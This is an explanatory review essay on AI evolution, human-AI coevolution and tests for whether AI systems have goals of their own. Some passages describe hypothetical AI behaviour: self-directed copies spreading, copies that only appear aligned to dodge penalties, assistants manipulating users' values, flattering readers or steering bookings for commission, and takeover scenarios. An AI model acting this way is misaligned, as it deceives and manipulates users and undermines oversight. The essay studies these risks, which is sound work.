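3. So people do not maximise a single fixed value.

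For the second step, he relies on experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Tversky gives the example of a man who sets out to buy a basic car for $2,089. The man agrees to power steering, then to a radio for $47 and better brakes for $64, because each adds so little to the price. When the total reaches $2,593, he decides he would prefer the basic car.

Agüera y Arcas replaces a single scale with the image of an ant on a tent. The ground around the tent represents death by starvation, cold, heat or some other cause. The ant has to stay off the ground, but evolution does little to determine where on the canvas it goes. Even a worm has to balance hunger against tiredness, and no amount of rest makes up for a lack of food.

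The argument counts against the view that people have one master value, and it supports the complaint that alignment research views human values too narrowly. It does not show that engineers could never build a system that maximises one number, since game-playing programs are trained to raise a score. Having many values does not prevent conflict either, since cats are no more maximisers than people are and still kill birds.

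In "Beyond Alignment", the chapter's last part, Agüera y Arcas discusses the best-known story of a maximiser, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI system that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Agüera y Arcas agrees that unlimited maximising would end badly whatever the goal. But he argues that intelligence is an ecology of diverse minds that model one another, and that anything that wiped out this diversity would become less intelligent. He therefore wants people to accept that their identity will drift and mix. He expects other kinds of intelligence to greatly outnumber human bodies, perhaps within a century, and the meaning of "we" to change as this happens. He thinks there will be no recognisable humans in ten million years.

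Ecologies can harm their members, and his own description of the jungle includes predators and parasites. If variety makes a system more intelligent, the system has a reason to preserve variety, but it could do so without preserving us. Letting the meaning of "we" drift also changes the question. If "we" comes to include whatever replaces us, then its values are ours by definition, even if nobody alive today would approve of them.

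### Wild or tame

Szathmáry, whose theory Agüera y Arcas builds on, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from it. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warns of a transition in which AI "will replace or at least dominate humans." He worries about what natural selection would do to AI systems, a question philosophers and safety researchers had by then been debating for three years.

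Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, began this debate with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some leave more successors than others, and the successors inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions. He expects selfish AI because selection usually produces selfish creatures, and the circumstances that favour altruism, such as kinship or expected reciprocity, are unlikely to apply between people and far more capable machines.

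*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" to describe any trait that expands AI's influence at the expense of humans. An AI system that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable successors is selfish by this definition, even if it has no wish to escape anyone's control. A travel assistant that nobody can replace because it alone holds ten years of bookings would be selfish too.

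In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions but think the conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the standard case, small random changes pass from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers make large changes on purpose and copy good ideas from their rivals. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Boudry's example, in the Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, is the dog, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. Even a ruthless market might favour docile machines if customers want them.

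Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems went feral, that is, reproduced without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They want humans to have absolute control over AI reproduction. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes their paper but thinks the feral scenario is further away than they suggest.

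Domestication better describes how companies develop AI now, but selection by humans can still have bad results. Breeders select for what they can see, and people who liked flat faces bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe. With AI, the breeder is usually a company. If it earns more from assistants that steer travellers towards bookings that pay commission, it has a reason to make more of them, and it would consider them tame because they do what it wants.

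Neither side of this debate supports the view that AI has no interests apart from ours. Sheepdogs are thoroughly domesticated, and their evolution has depended on people for thousands of years, but they still have desires of their own, such as wanting to eat their owners' food.

### Helpfulness as insurance

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use a mathematical model to examine when this would be true. They treat each cycle of training and deployment as a generation, and therefore as reproduction, whereas Rainey regards it as an update to a single system.

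In a hypothetical example, thousands of copies of a travel assistant run on the same software, and their earnings pay for more copies. A self-directed copy spends everything it earns on new copies, while an aligned copy spends a share *c* on benefiting people, such as by finding them cheaper rooms. In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy leaves *m* successors and an aligned one leaves only *m*(1 − *c*).

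With probability *p*, a cycle brings a shock that hits the whole family at once, such as a failure of the shared software. People then restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *H* be the number of successors that human help gives a restored copy, and *A* the number that any copy leaves without help. If a fraction *f* of the copies is aligned, the family's average growth per cycle is

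*p* log[*A* + (1 − *s*)*H* + *frH*] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *fc*)],

where *r* = 2*s* − 1 measures how strongly people favour aligned copies. The logarithms are there because growth compounds, so a family that doubles nine times and then dies out has gained nothing. More alignment raises the first term, which covers shocks, and lowers the second, which covers normal cycles. As long as people favour aligned copies at all, selection favours the fraction

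*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/*r*,

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.

Suppose a shock comes once in 20 cycles on average, helping people costs a tenth of a copy's earnings, people restore only aligned copies, and the family cannot restore itself. Then *f*\* is 0.05/0.1, or one half. For example, let *m* be 2 and *H* be 1. A wholly self-directed family dies out at the first shock. Over 20 cycles with one shock, a wholly aligned family multiplies by 1.8 nineteen times and keeps its size once. A half-aligned family multiplies by 1.9 nineteen times and halves once, so it ends up about 40 per cent larger than the wholly aligned one. Helping people works like insurance, and in this case the family does best by insuring only half its copies.

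This effect requires people to favour the particular copies that helped them. Dependence on humans is not enough, because if aligned copies merely made people richer or more numerous, rival families of copies would benefit equally without contributing. Rewards in normal times can have a larger effect. In the same example, a bonus worth 20 per cent of a copy's earnings would make full alignment the best strategy if aligned copies received it three times out of four and self-directed copies one time out of four.

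### How the insurance lapses

Without such rewards, the advantage is easily lost. In the example, selection favours zero alignment if *s* falls below about 74 per cent, or if the family's own capacity to recover exceeds about 53 per cent of what people provide. The family could invest in that capacity, and once doing so protects it using fewer resources than helping people does, selection switches completely to self-reliance.

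The calculation also assumes that each copy acts independently. If all the copies in a family do the same thing in each cycle, which seems plausible for copies of one model, the family can no longer protect half of its copies by having them act differently from the rest. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example, alignment now disappears at about 16 per cent self-reliance instead of 53 per cent.

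People may also stop checking which assistants really helped, because checking takes effort and those who don't check enjoy the same cheaper rooms. If the benefits are entirely shared, selection among humans eliminates the people who check.

Even an AI population that remains partly aligned may not be aligned enough for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao write human population growth as

*γ* + *Λ*[*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*],

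where *γ* is growth without AI, *b* the benefit from aligned activity, *d* the harm from self-directed activity, and *Λ* a weight that increases as AI becomes more common relative to people. If *Λ* can grow without limit, *f* has to exceed *d*/(*b* + *d*). When the harm is twice the benefit, that means two thirds, and the half-aligned family falls short.

What happens next depends on whether the AI can recover from shocks without human help. If it can't, a shrinking human population restores less and less of it, so the AI population collapses and people recover. If it can, people may die out while the AI keeps growing. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions and different shocks, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. In the two runs that Lo and Zhao illustrate, humans survived when the AI suffered five early shocks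 and declined when it suffered only one, because frequent AI failures gave the human population time to grow.

Punishing self-directed copies helps only up to a point. In one example, selection favours real compliance if the penalty removes between 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's successors. Harsher penalties favour copies that only appear aligned, because these avoid the penalties that evaluators sometimes impose on honest copies by mistake. Alignment may also fade once the penalties stop. If people then restore copies indiscriminately and helping leaves a copy with 5 per cent fewer successors, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies falls to about 8 per cent of its earlier value over 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

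Nobody knows realistic values for most of these quantities. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations without rewards or self-restoration, and selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4 per cent of them. When they relaxed four of the assumptions together, it did so in 99.7 per cent. They rightly warn against reading either number as a probability. The model is more useful for identifying what cooperation depends on than for predicting whether it will last.

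Lo and Zhao define alignment by behaviour and its effects on reproduction, so a copy that finds cheap rooms counts as aligned whether it cares about travellers, cares only about being restored, or has no goals at all. Their model therefore doesn't establish whether an AI system has a goal of its own. It does show that people and AI can come into conflict even when the AI has no goal of its own, because copies that do nothing for people can still spread.

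### Offspring and values

Two lineages can evolve together without sharing interests. Cheetahs and gazelles are fast partly because of each other, but each would be better off if the other were slower. Two lineages share an evolutionary interest only to the extent that the same events help both reproduce. Lo and Zhao's model describes circumstances in which people and AI share an interest in this sense, and several ways they could stop sharing it.

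A merger would bring the interests of humans and AI closer together, but even mitochondria have interests that can conflict with those of the rest of the organism. Thyme plants inherit mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, and some carry mitochondrial genes that stop the plant from making pollen. This doesn't harm the mitochondria, but it leaves the plant's other genes with only seeds as a way to reach the next generation.

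Reproductive interests also differ from values. Agüera y Arcas reports that women in Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had about seven children each in 1960 and fewer than two by the 2010s, after their countries grew rich. Evidently, people who can support large families often want something else. He also notes that nobody thinks battery chickens have done well just because there are so many of them. This is a problem for Lo and Zhao, who measure what AI does for humans by the growth of the human population. An assistant that children inherited, and that helped their families grow, would fully share their reproductive interests, but it might still ignore what they want, for example by sending a woman who wanted a quiet room to a resort full of toddlers.

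## How AI systems change the values they are measured against, 2019 to 2026

An AI assistant that ignores what people want can also help change what they want, so their wants may soon match what it does. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen. Unlike biological coevolution, this process doesn't require reproduction, and it can finish within a few weeks.

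Their main example is the recommender, a program that suggests videos, products or routes. People choose among its suggestions, and the platform retrains it on their choices. Its new suggestions then affect what people choose next. Suppose a man watches a video about sourdough because it was at the top of his list. The recommender shows him six more, and by spring he bakes every weekend. His viewing history would look the same whether he was already interested in baking or became interested because of the recommendations.

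Librarians, friends and television advertisements also influence what people choose, but Pedreschi and colleagues think recommenders differ from them in five ways. Recommenders are on every online platform, and they persuade well because they draw on detailed personal data. They record what they suggested and what people did next. Platforms can retrain them quickly with little human oversight, and the number of interactions between users and products is enormous.

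Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program sent police to the districts where it predicted the most crime. The officers found more crime there because they were present, and their reports led the program to send them back. The simulated pattern of crime drifted away from the historical record, although changing how the program used new reports could correct this. In a mathematical model of users' interests, a recommender with perfect information about what people liked narrowed their interests quickly. A larger pool of items and some randomness in people's choices slowed the narrowing.

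The policing program's predictions could be checked against a historical record that existed independently of them, but nobody has a record of what the baker would have come to like without the recommender. Researchers usually see what users chose but not what the platform had suggested, and they don't know how often platforms retrain their systems. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that studies often contradict one another because they use different data and methods. There is little doubt that the loop exists, but its long-term effect on what people value is largely unknown.

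### Changing opinions

The effect of an AI system on its users is the easier half of the loop to study. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

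People who wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that side in any given sentence. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The assistant that criticised social media shifted people's views the other way. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider small.

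Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help from the assistant, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post moved towards the assistant's view. This suggests that paid participants were not just accepting suggestions to finish sooner. Among participants whose opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30 per cent said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch's team did not ask people for their opinions beforehand, so they could compare groups but not track changes in individuals. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others addressed this limitation in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the paper's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised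 testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point more favourable to it, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. This was true even of the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the assistant's words. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks before they wrote. People who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its view, while those who wrote alone did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

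*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one reason people feel in control. The writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had supplied the ideas they chose from.

Warnings may work better when they give people a reason to see the AI as an opponent. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment from the winter of 2025–26 in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had reason to think it biased, and some of them had read that its training data favoured the other party's sources. These people knew they were in an argument, which someone finishing a sentence with an AI's help may not realise.

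Reading an AI summary can be enough to influence people. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants looked at mock search results on disputed public issues. Those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes, intended actions and policy support towards its position. Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened only the effect on attitudes.

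These experiments give good evidence that AI can shift opinions in one sitting. Williams-Ceci's team did not test whether the shift lasts for months or grows with repeated use, which matters more for the claim that AI helps form people's values.

### Small errors that grow

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people to an AI system and back to other people. They showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time.

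New participants then did the task with the program. In each round, they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. At the start, they called about 50 per cent of the groups more sad. By the last round, they called 61 per cent more sad even before seeing the program's answer. When other people took the program's place, the bias did not grow.

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When a program can find little pattern in the individual answers, it can still do slightly better than chance by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the program on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", and it classified every group as "more sad".

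In another experiment, people judged what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their own judgements, and a biased one made them worse. Both algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. AI can therefore influence people for the better, though they are poor judges of when it does.

Glickman and Sharot tested one pass through the loop and did not retrain the program on the second group's answers. They could measure people's errors because the tasks with faces and dots had correct answers, but nobody has such answers for how much a person should value privacy or ambition.

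### Opinions and values

A person can change her opinion without changing her values. A mother who cares most about her children's health may oppose fracking after reading that it pollutes wells, then stop opposing it when tests show the local water is clean. Opposition to the death penalty is harder to classify. People may oppose it because courts make mistakes or because they think the state should never kill, and a five-point scale doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

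*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested moral attitudes more directly, using language models programmed with either a deontological or a utilitarian outlook. In a deontological outlook, some acts are wrong even when they would have good results, while a utilitarian outlook judges acts by their overall results. In one study of about 270 people, talking to the deontological model strengthened deontological inclinations by 0.77 standard deviations and weakened utilitarian ones by 0.75. Talking to the utilitarian model strengthened utilitarian inclinations by 0.67 but left deontological ones unchanged.

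These effects are more than three times as large as those in Jakesch's survey, and they concern how people weigh one consideration against another, which is much closer to a value than a view about school tests is. But people may also have learned what kind of answer seemed to be expected in the conversation. A follow-up weeks later is a better test, and Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, with 53 participants and a chatbot designed to push them towards particular moral judgements. The shift was larger after two weeks than straight after the conversation. Participants' views on punishment did not change, which suggests that they had revised some judgements but not their whole moral outlook. The sample is too small to settle the matter.

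The chatbots in both studies had instructions to take a side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) instead used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as ordinary thinking partners. In each of three rounds, 200 adults read about someone's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some discussed the dilemma with one of the models before writing their advice, while the rest read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily moved people's priorities towards values centred on the individual. Since values are standing preferences, a shift that soon fades may only reflect which values a person had in mind at the time, though it could still affect the advice they give before it fades.

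So far, the evidence that AI changes values is weaker than the evidence that it changes opinions. Repeated temporary shifts might add up over years of daily use, but no experiment has run long enough to test this.

### Rewards that an AI system can influence

In 2019, before most of the experiments, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned on theoretical grounds that an AI system designed to satisfy people's future preferences would have a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy. He later worked out the implications with Carroll, Foote and colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

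A reward function scores an AI system's actions, and the system learns to raise its total score. Developers usually treat one fixed function as a stand-in for what people want. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

They give the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob would give being shown them a score of −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives the next showing +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his old self. His old self wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories and his new self wants it always to, so no policy is best for both.

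Let *R*(*x*, *θ*) be the score that Bob gives to event *x* when he is in state of mind *θ*. One way to add up the scores is to let him judge each event as he is at the time:

*R*(*x*₁, *θ*₁) + *R*(*x*₂, *θ*₂) + *R*(*x*₃, *θ*₃) + …

The system loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob conspiracy content, gains them back the second time, and comes out ahead the third time. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders trained to maximize clicks over time work roughly like this.

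Using *θ*₁ in every term lets the original Bob judge everything. This protects him if the system learned his preferences before he saw any conspiracy theories. But if it learned them afterwards, it will keep him as he is and draw him back if he starts to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

A third method lets Bob judge everything at the end. Even a single showing then scores well, because Bob approves of it once he has seen it. Developers do something similar when they ask people to compare a chatbot's answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can reward a chatbot for flattering readers, projecting false authority or leaving out inconvenient facts, if doing so makes readers more likely to approve.

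A system that serves a person's original preferences may still change them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and will then keep him writing although he is miserable.

Making the system plan less far ahead does not always help either. It would protect Bob, because converting him increases the system's reward only from the third step. But misleading headlines get clicks immediately and lose readers' trust later, so a short-sighted system has a stronger incentive to use them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts, and all had serious drawbacks. Some rewarded influence that people would object to, while others were so cautious that the system's best option was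 often to do nothing.

One of the eight allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. A good mathematics tutor might meet this condition, since pupils could be glad of the course both before and after taking it. In Bob's case, the system can meet it only by leaving him alone.

Bob and the poet are invented examples, so they show that these methods can fail but not how often real systems fail. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. That comparison is sensible for someone who starts using a recommender at forty, but if a child has talked to an AI tutor since she was five, nobody can say how her preferences would have developed without it.

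### When the target moves

A forecast of heavy traffic can clear a road by sending drivers elsewhere. Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) borrows the idea to describe what he calls "performative target shift", in which an AI system's actions may change the preferences and values against which people later judge it. For example, he suggests that widespread contact with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency. A system that most people would have called overbearing in 2026 could then seem well behaved, even if it hadn't changed.

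Großmann distinguishes target shift from the older problems of deciding which human values to use as the standard and finding out what people want. It would remain even if alignment researchers solved both. He concludes that nobody can certify a system as aligned once and for all, and that monitoring has to continue after its release. These conclusions follow if values do shift, but he argues only that they may and does not measure how far they have. His account also assumes that an AI system's aims are distinct from people's values, since otherwise there would be nothing to pull those values away from where they were.

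Simple arithmetic can illustrate this. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a woman and her travel assistant each place some value on luxury in a hotel, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else matters). Her value is *h* and the assistant's is *a*. After each trip, she moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant, and it moves three tenths of the way towards her:

*h* gains 0.1(*a* − *h*), and *a* gains 0.3(*h* − *a*).

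She starts at 0 and the assistant at 1. After one trip they are at 0.1 and 0.7, and after two at 0.16 and 0.52. The gap shrinks by 40 per cent each time, and both settle at 0.25. They end up closer to her starting point because the assistant moves three times as far as she does on each trip.

Now suppose the assistant never moves. She still goes a tenth of the way towards it after each trip, so after 22 trips the gap is less than a tenth of its original size, and in the long run both are at 1. If instead she never moves and the assistant does, both end at 0.

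An auditor who checks only at the end will find perfect agreement in all three cases. But in the second case, the assistant's value differed from hers from the start, and she gave up her own. So agreement at the end does not show that the AI had no distinct value. The auditor would also need to know what each of them valued at first and whose value changed.

### A standard for reflection, or adjustment on both sides

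One response to target shift is to judge AI systems by what people would want on reflection instead of what they want now. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a demanding version called coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. People use modest versions of this idea all the time. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant refuses, it follows the standard she set when she was thinking about her health.

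This response prevents the system from improving its score just by changing what people want, but somebody has to decide which reflections count. Alice may have set the rule in a panic after reading an alarming article, and her later request may be the considered one. Carroll and colleagues add that optimising for one privileged standard can still push people away from it, as happened to the poet. People may also reflect with the help of an AI system. The information scientist Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes that the idea didn't come from earlier conversations with AI.

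In "After Alignment", a talk published by Antikythera, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton says that alignment should run in two directions, with "AI aligning to culture's wisdom, culture to AI's disclosures". He thinks this because, in his view, AI both reflects human culture and goes beyond it. He points out that some critics call AI dangerous because it reproduces human prejudice and inequality, while others call it dangerous because it departs from human values, and that these two complaints are hard to combine.

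Bratton uses "disclosures" to mean what a technology reveals about the world. Telescopes forced people to accept that they were not at the centre of the universe, and climate science depends on computer models of the whole planet. Making these instruments agree with what people already believed would have been a mistake. Bratton considers ordinary alignment work necessary to make AI do what people intend, but too narrow to guide the long-term development of intelligence.

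Bratton's examples are persuasive about knowledge. Glickman and Sharot's results with an accurate algorithm also support him, since people judged the dots better after learning from it. But astronomers could check what a telescope showed by looking through another one. If a chatbot gradually leads someone to care less about her friends, there may be no comparable check. Bob could also describe his new beliefs as something the AI had disclosed to him. Two-way alignment therefore needs a way to tell learning from manipulation, especially since people in the dots experiment underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

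Other researchers are trying to determine which changes are acceptable. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) and defined value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Großmann prefers this definition to those that treat alignment as a fixed property of a system. It allows both sides to change, but by itself it would also allow the process that turned the woman's 0 into a 1.

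*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so the fact that a system satisfies people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects those people or has shaped them into compliance. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also objects to fixed targets, and cites Kanwal and Tran's proposal to treat alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

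The two camps are closer than they seem. A reflective standard has to change when people learn something, or it becomes another form of lock-in, while those who favor mutual adjustment still need some standard for rejecting Bob's conversion. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose a fair procedure for settling which principles AI should follow when people's values differ, which could provide such a standard. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but points out that people would then disagree about what makes a procedure fair.

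### Shaping and separating

Over a short period, things that shape each other can be cleanly separated, which contradicts a premise that the argument from mutual influence needs. Jakesch's team had instructed each assistant which side to favour, and they knew what people wrote and thought without one, so they could attribute the difference between 35 and 45 per cent to the assistant.

The premise is more plausible over a lifetime, as a claim about origin. Nobody can raise half a country with AI and half without it, and keep the halves apart for thirty years. It may eventually be impossible to tell which of a person's values came from AI, and which features of an AI system came from people influenced by earlier systems.

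Even then, the values can differ in content. In the hotel illustration, the woman and the assistant had no influences except each other, so they were bound to end up agreeing unless neither of them moved. Suppose instead that her friends pull her back towards 0 as strongly as the assistant pulls her up, and that the developer, which earns more from expensive rooms, pulls the assistant towards 1 as strongly as she pulls it down:

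*h* gains 0.1(*a* − *h*) + 0.1(0 − *h*), and *a* gains 0.3(*h* − *a*) + 0.3(1 − *a*).

Now she settles at one third and the assistant at two thirds. Each position depends partly on the other, and the two will move no closer. This is still only arithmetic, but it shows that two values can shape each other indefinitely without becoming the same.

For people who grow up with AI, twins are a better comparison than the married couple. Twins influence each other from infancy, before either has settled values, and they may never know which of them liked football first. They can still have different goals, as when one wants to leave home at eighteen and the other wants to stay.

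The twins have separate bodies and lives, and a defender of the argument may reasonably doubt that an AI system has anything equivalent to keep its values apart from ours. Mutual influence can't resolve that doubt, which is about what sort of thing an AI system is. A better test of whether an assistant has a distinct value would be to examine the assistant before it has interacted with its user, or to have the user suddenly change her wishes and see whether the assistant's value changes too.

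## Tests for whether an AI system has goals of its own, 2024 to 2026

Suppose an auditor tests a travel assistant before anyone has used it and finds that it already favours expensive hotels. She tells it to look for the best value, but it keeps booking expensive ones. The preference evidently did not come from a user, and instructions do not remove it. This doesn't show that the assistant has a goal, because a lift with a stuck button also fails to respond to instructions. If the assistant does have a goal, that goal might be the developer's rather than its own.

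Philosophers have developed five tests that could help determine whether an AI system has goals of its own. Three mainly concern whether the system has a goal at all: whether assuming a goal predicts its behaviour, whether something inside the system represents the goal and drives its actions, and whether a selection process gave the system the function of pursuing it. The other two concern whose goal it is, based on whether the system maintains itself, and so has something to lose, and whether it endorses the goal on reflection.

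### Prediction

A chess player can predict, without looking inside her opponent's head, that he won't give away his queen for nothing, because she assumes that he wants to win and knows the rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of success the test of having a mind. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them explains its behaviour well, whatever it is made of. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed.

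In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein apply this test to language models. One doubt is that a model only produces text, so it has little opportunity to act. They answer that a person who could only write messages would still want things, and that some models now control robot arms. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and neither player gets any if the responder refuses. GPT-3 offered more as proposer after playing responder. GPT-4 didn't change its offers, but it asked for less as responder after playing proposer.

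Goldstein and Levinstein find this suggestive but not decisive, because a slight change in the wording of a question may make a model behave very differently, which is hard to explain by a single goal. They consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess today and another wants to write you a good poem tomorrow. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the variation, and the model doesn't always say what it believes.

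These replies have different implications for whether AI goals are separate from ours. If each conversation has its own agent, the goal comes from the user's request and ends with the conversation. A goal of pleasing the user would outlast the conversation and could conflict with what the user wants. For example, a woman who asks whether her business plan is sound wants the truth, but an assistant that aims to please her may tell her the plan is brilliant even if it isn't.

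An erratic answer doesn't always show that a model lacks a goal. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. Many people also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Lapses should be treated with the same caution in tests for goals, since a dieter who eats a slice of cake may still want to lose weight.

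The main objection to the prediction test is that it is too easy to pass. Grzankowski and colleagues note that under a coarse version, simple chatbots and chess computers would have beliefs. The test is also poor at distinguishing a system's own goals from goals it has taken on for someone else. For example, anyone who assumes that the receptionist from the agency wants the engineering firm to win its contract will predict her behaviour very well while she works there. They would have to see her at another firm to discover that she was working for her wages.

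### Inner representation

Two travel assistants might book the same hotels for different reasons. One has an internal state that represents price and steers the assistant towards expensive hotels, while the other always picks the first hotel on a list that happens to start with the most expensive. The prediction test can't distinguish them until somebody reorders the list. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske would distinguish them even before then, because they hold that a belief or desire requires an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour.

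Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that language models represent things. Their main example is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

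A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so Li's team altered the model's internal activity to represent a different board. The model's moves changed accordingly. The team also trained the model without any games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves. It did equally well on those games, so it had not just memorised the ones it was trained on.

Representing a board is different from wanting to win on it. The Othello model learned to produce legal moves, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it preferred good ones. Instability is a problem here too, because a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another is a poor candidate for a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models may represent the world without having desires. They still expect this test to become easier to apply than the prediction test, since researchers can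 inspect everything that happens inside a model but not inside a person.

The auditor could use the same method by looking for a state in the assistant that tracks price, altering it and seeing whether the assistant switches to cheaper rooms. If it does, she has found what drives the bookings, but the state could be there because the developer wanted commission. Followers of Dennett would also object that a system doesn't need such an inner state to have a goal. If a visitor from another planet spent years looking for her lost brother, we would say she wanted to find him, even if surgeons found nothing in her head that represented him.

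### Selected function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. The philosopher Ruth Millikan used this idea to explain how mental states can be about things. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it also applies to language models, because training works by selection too. It keeps the settings that reduce the model's errors and changes the ones that don't. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random while training adjusts each setting in the direction that reduces error, because in both cases there is a standard by which the system can succeed or fail.

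Sceptics reply that the only function training gives a model is to predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model may have to represent the world to predict words well, for example when the words come from a physics textbook. Grzankowski and colleagues add that predicting the next word is not a single task. Someone who completes the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" predicts a word and also draws a conclusion.

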